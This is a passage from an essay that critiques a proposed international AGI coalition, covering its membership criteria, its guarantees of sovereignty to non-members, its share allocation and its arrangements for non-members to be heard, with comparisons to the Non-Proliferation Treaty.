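| A fixed end date | The case for temporary trusteeship | A say before that date |

Published criteria matter because countries can work towards meeting them. Pax Silica's criteria are unclear. Bean notes that critics ask why it leaves out Canada and Mexico, and its American organiser, Jacob Helberg, said only that it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group" (The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*).

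The published criteria must also be ones that outsiders can meet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country could qualify afterwards. MacAskill's plan has a milder version of this problem. Indonesia, for example, could buy shares and join, but it could never become a founder, and the board could reject it even if it offered the money and accepted the rules.

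The plan's guarantee of sovereignty has a more serious defect. The project would promise not to use AI to violate a country's sovereignty only if the board judged that country to be in "good standing", meaning it had followed the training rules and had not attacked a member. It seems reasonable to withhold profits or chips from a government that breaks a safety rule, but protection from conquest should not depend on the board's approval. Indonesians have a right not to be conquered, whatever their government has trained. The coalition could still reserve the right to stop a dangerous training run by proportionate means, and let an independent tribunal review what it did.

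Even an unconditional promise might be broken. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later. A non-member would be safer if other governments held keys to the project's most dangerous systems.

The plan reserves 10 per cent of the project's shares for countries in good standing, but this amounts to little per person. Half of the reserved shares are divided equally between countries and half by population. If every UN member qualified, Nigeria would get about 0.17 per cent of the project's shares. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, that would come to about $7 per Nigerian, compared with about $1,500 per American. The plan also promises non-members a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which could be worth far more, but it does not define "fair".

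A hearing would be the easiest condition to meet. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN dialogue on AI that already brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. The coalition's board could appear there every year, present its main plans and answer objections in writing. It should also take evidence from individuals, because MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. If only governments could speak, people living under those governments would have neither a vote nor a hearing.

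MacAskill and Hadshar want an end date because they think people will design better arrangements later, with more time and the help of AGI. The draft treaty does not specify who takes part in the new negotiations, which matters a great deal to outsiders. If only members do, the woman in Jakarta could wait until 2045 and then get another arrangement that other countries had chosen for her. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a date for reconsideration, 25 years after it came into force. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament. But those countries took part in the decision, and the coalition's founders could promise non-members a part in the new negotiations.
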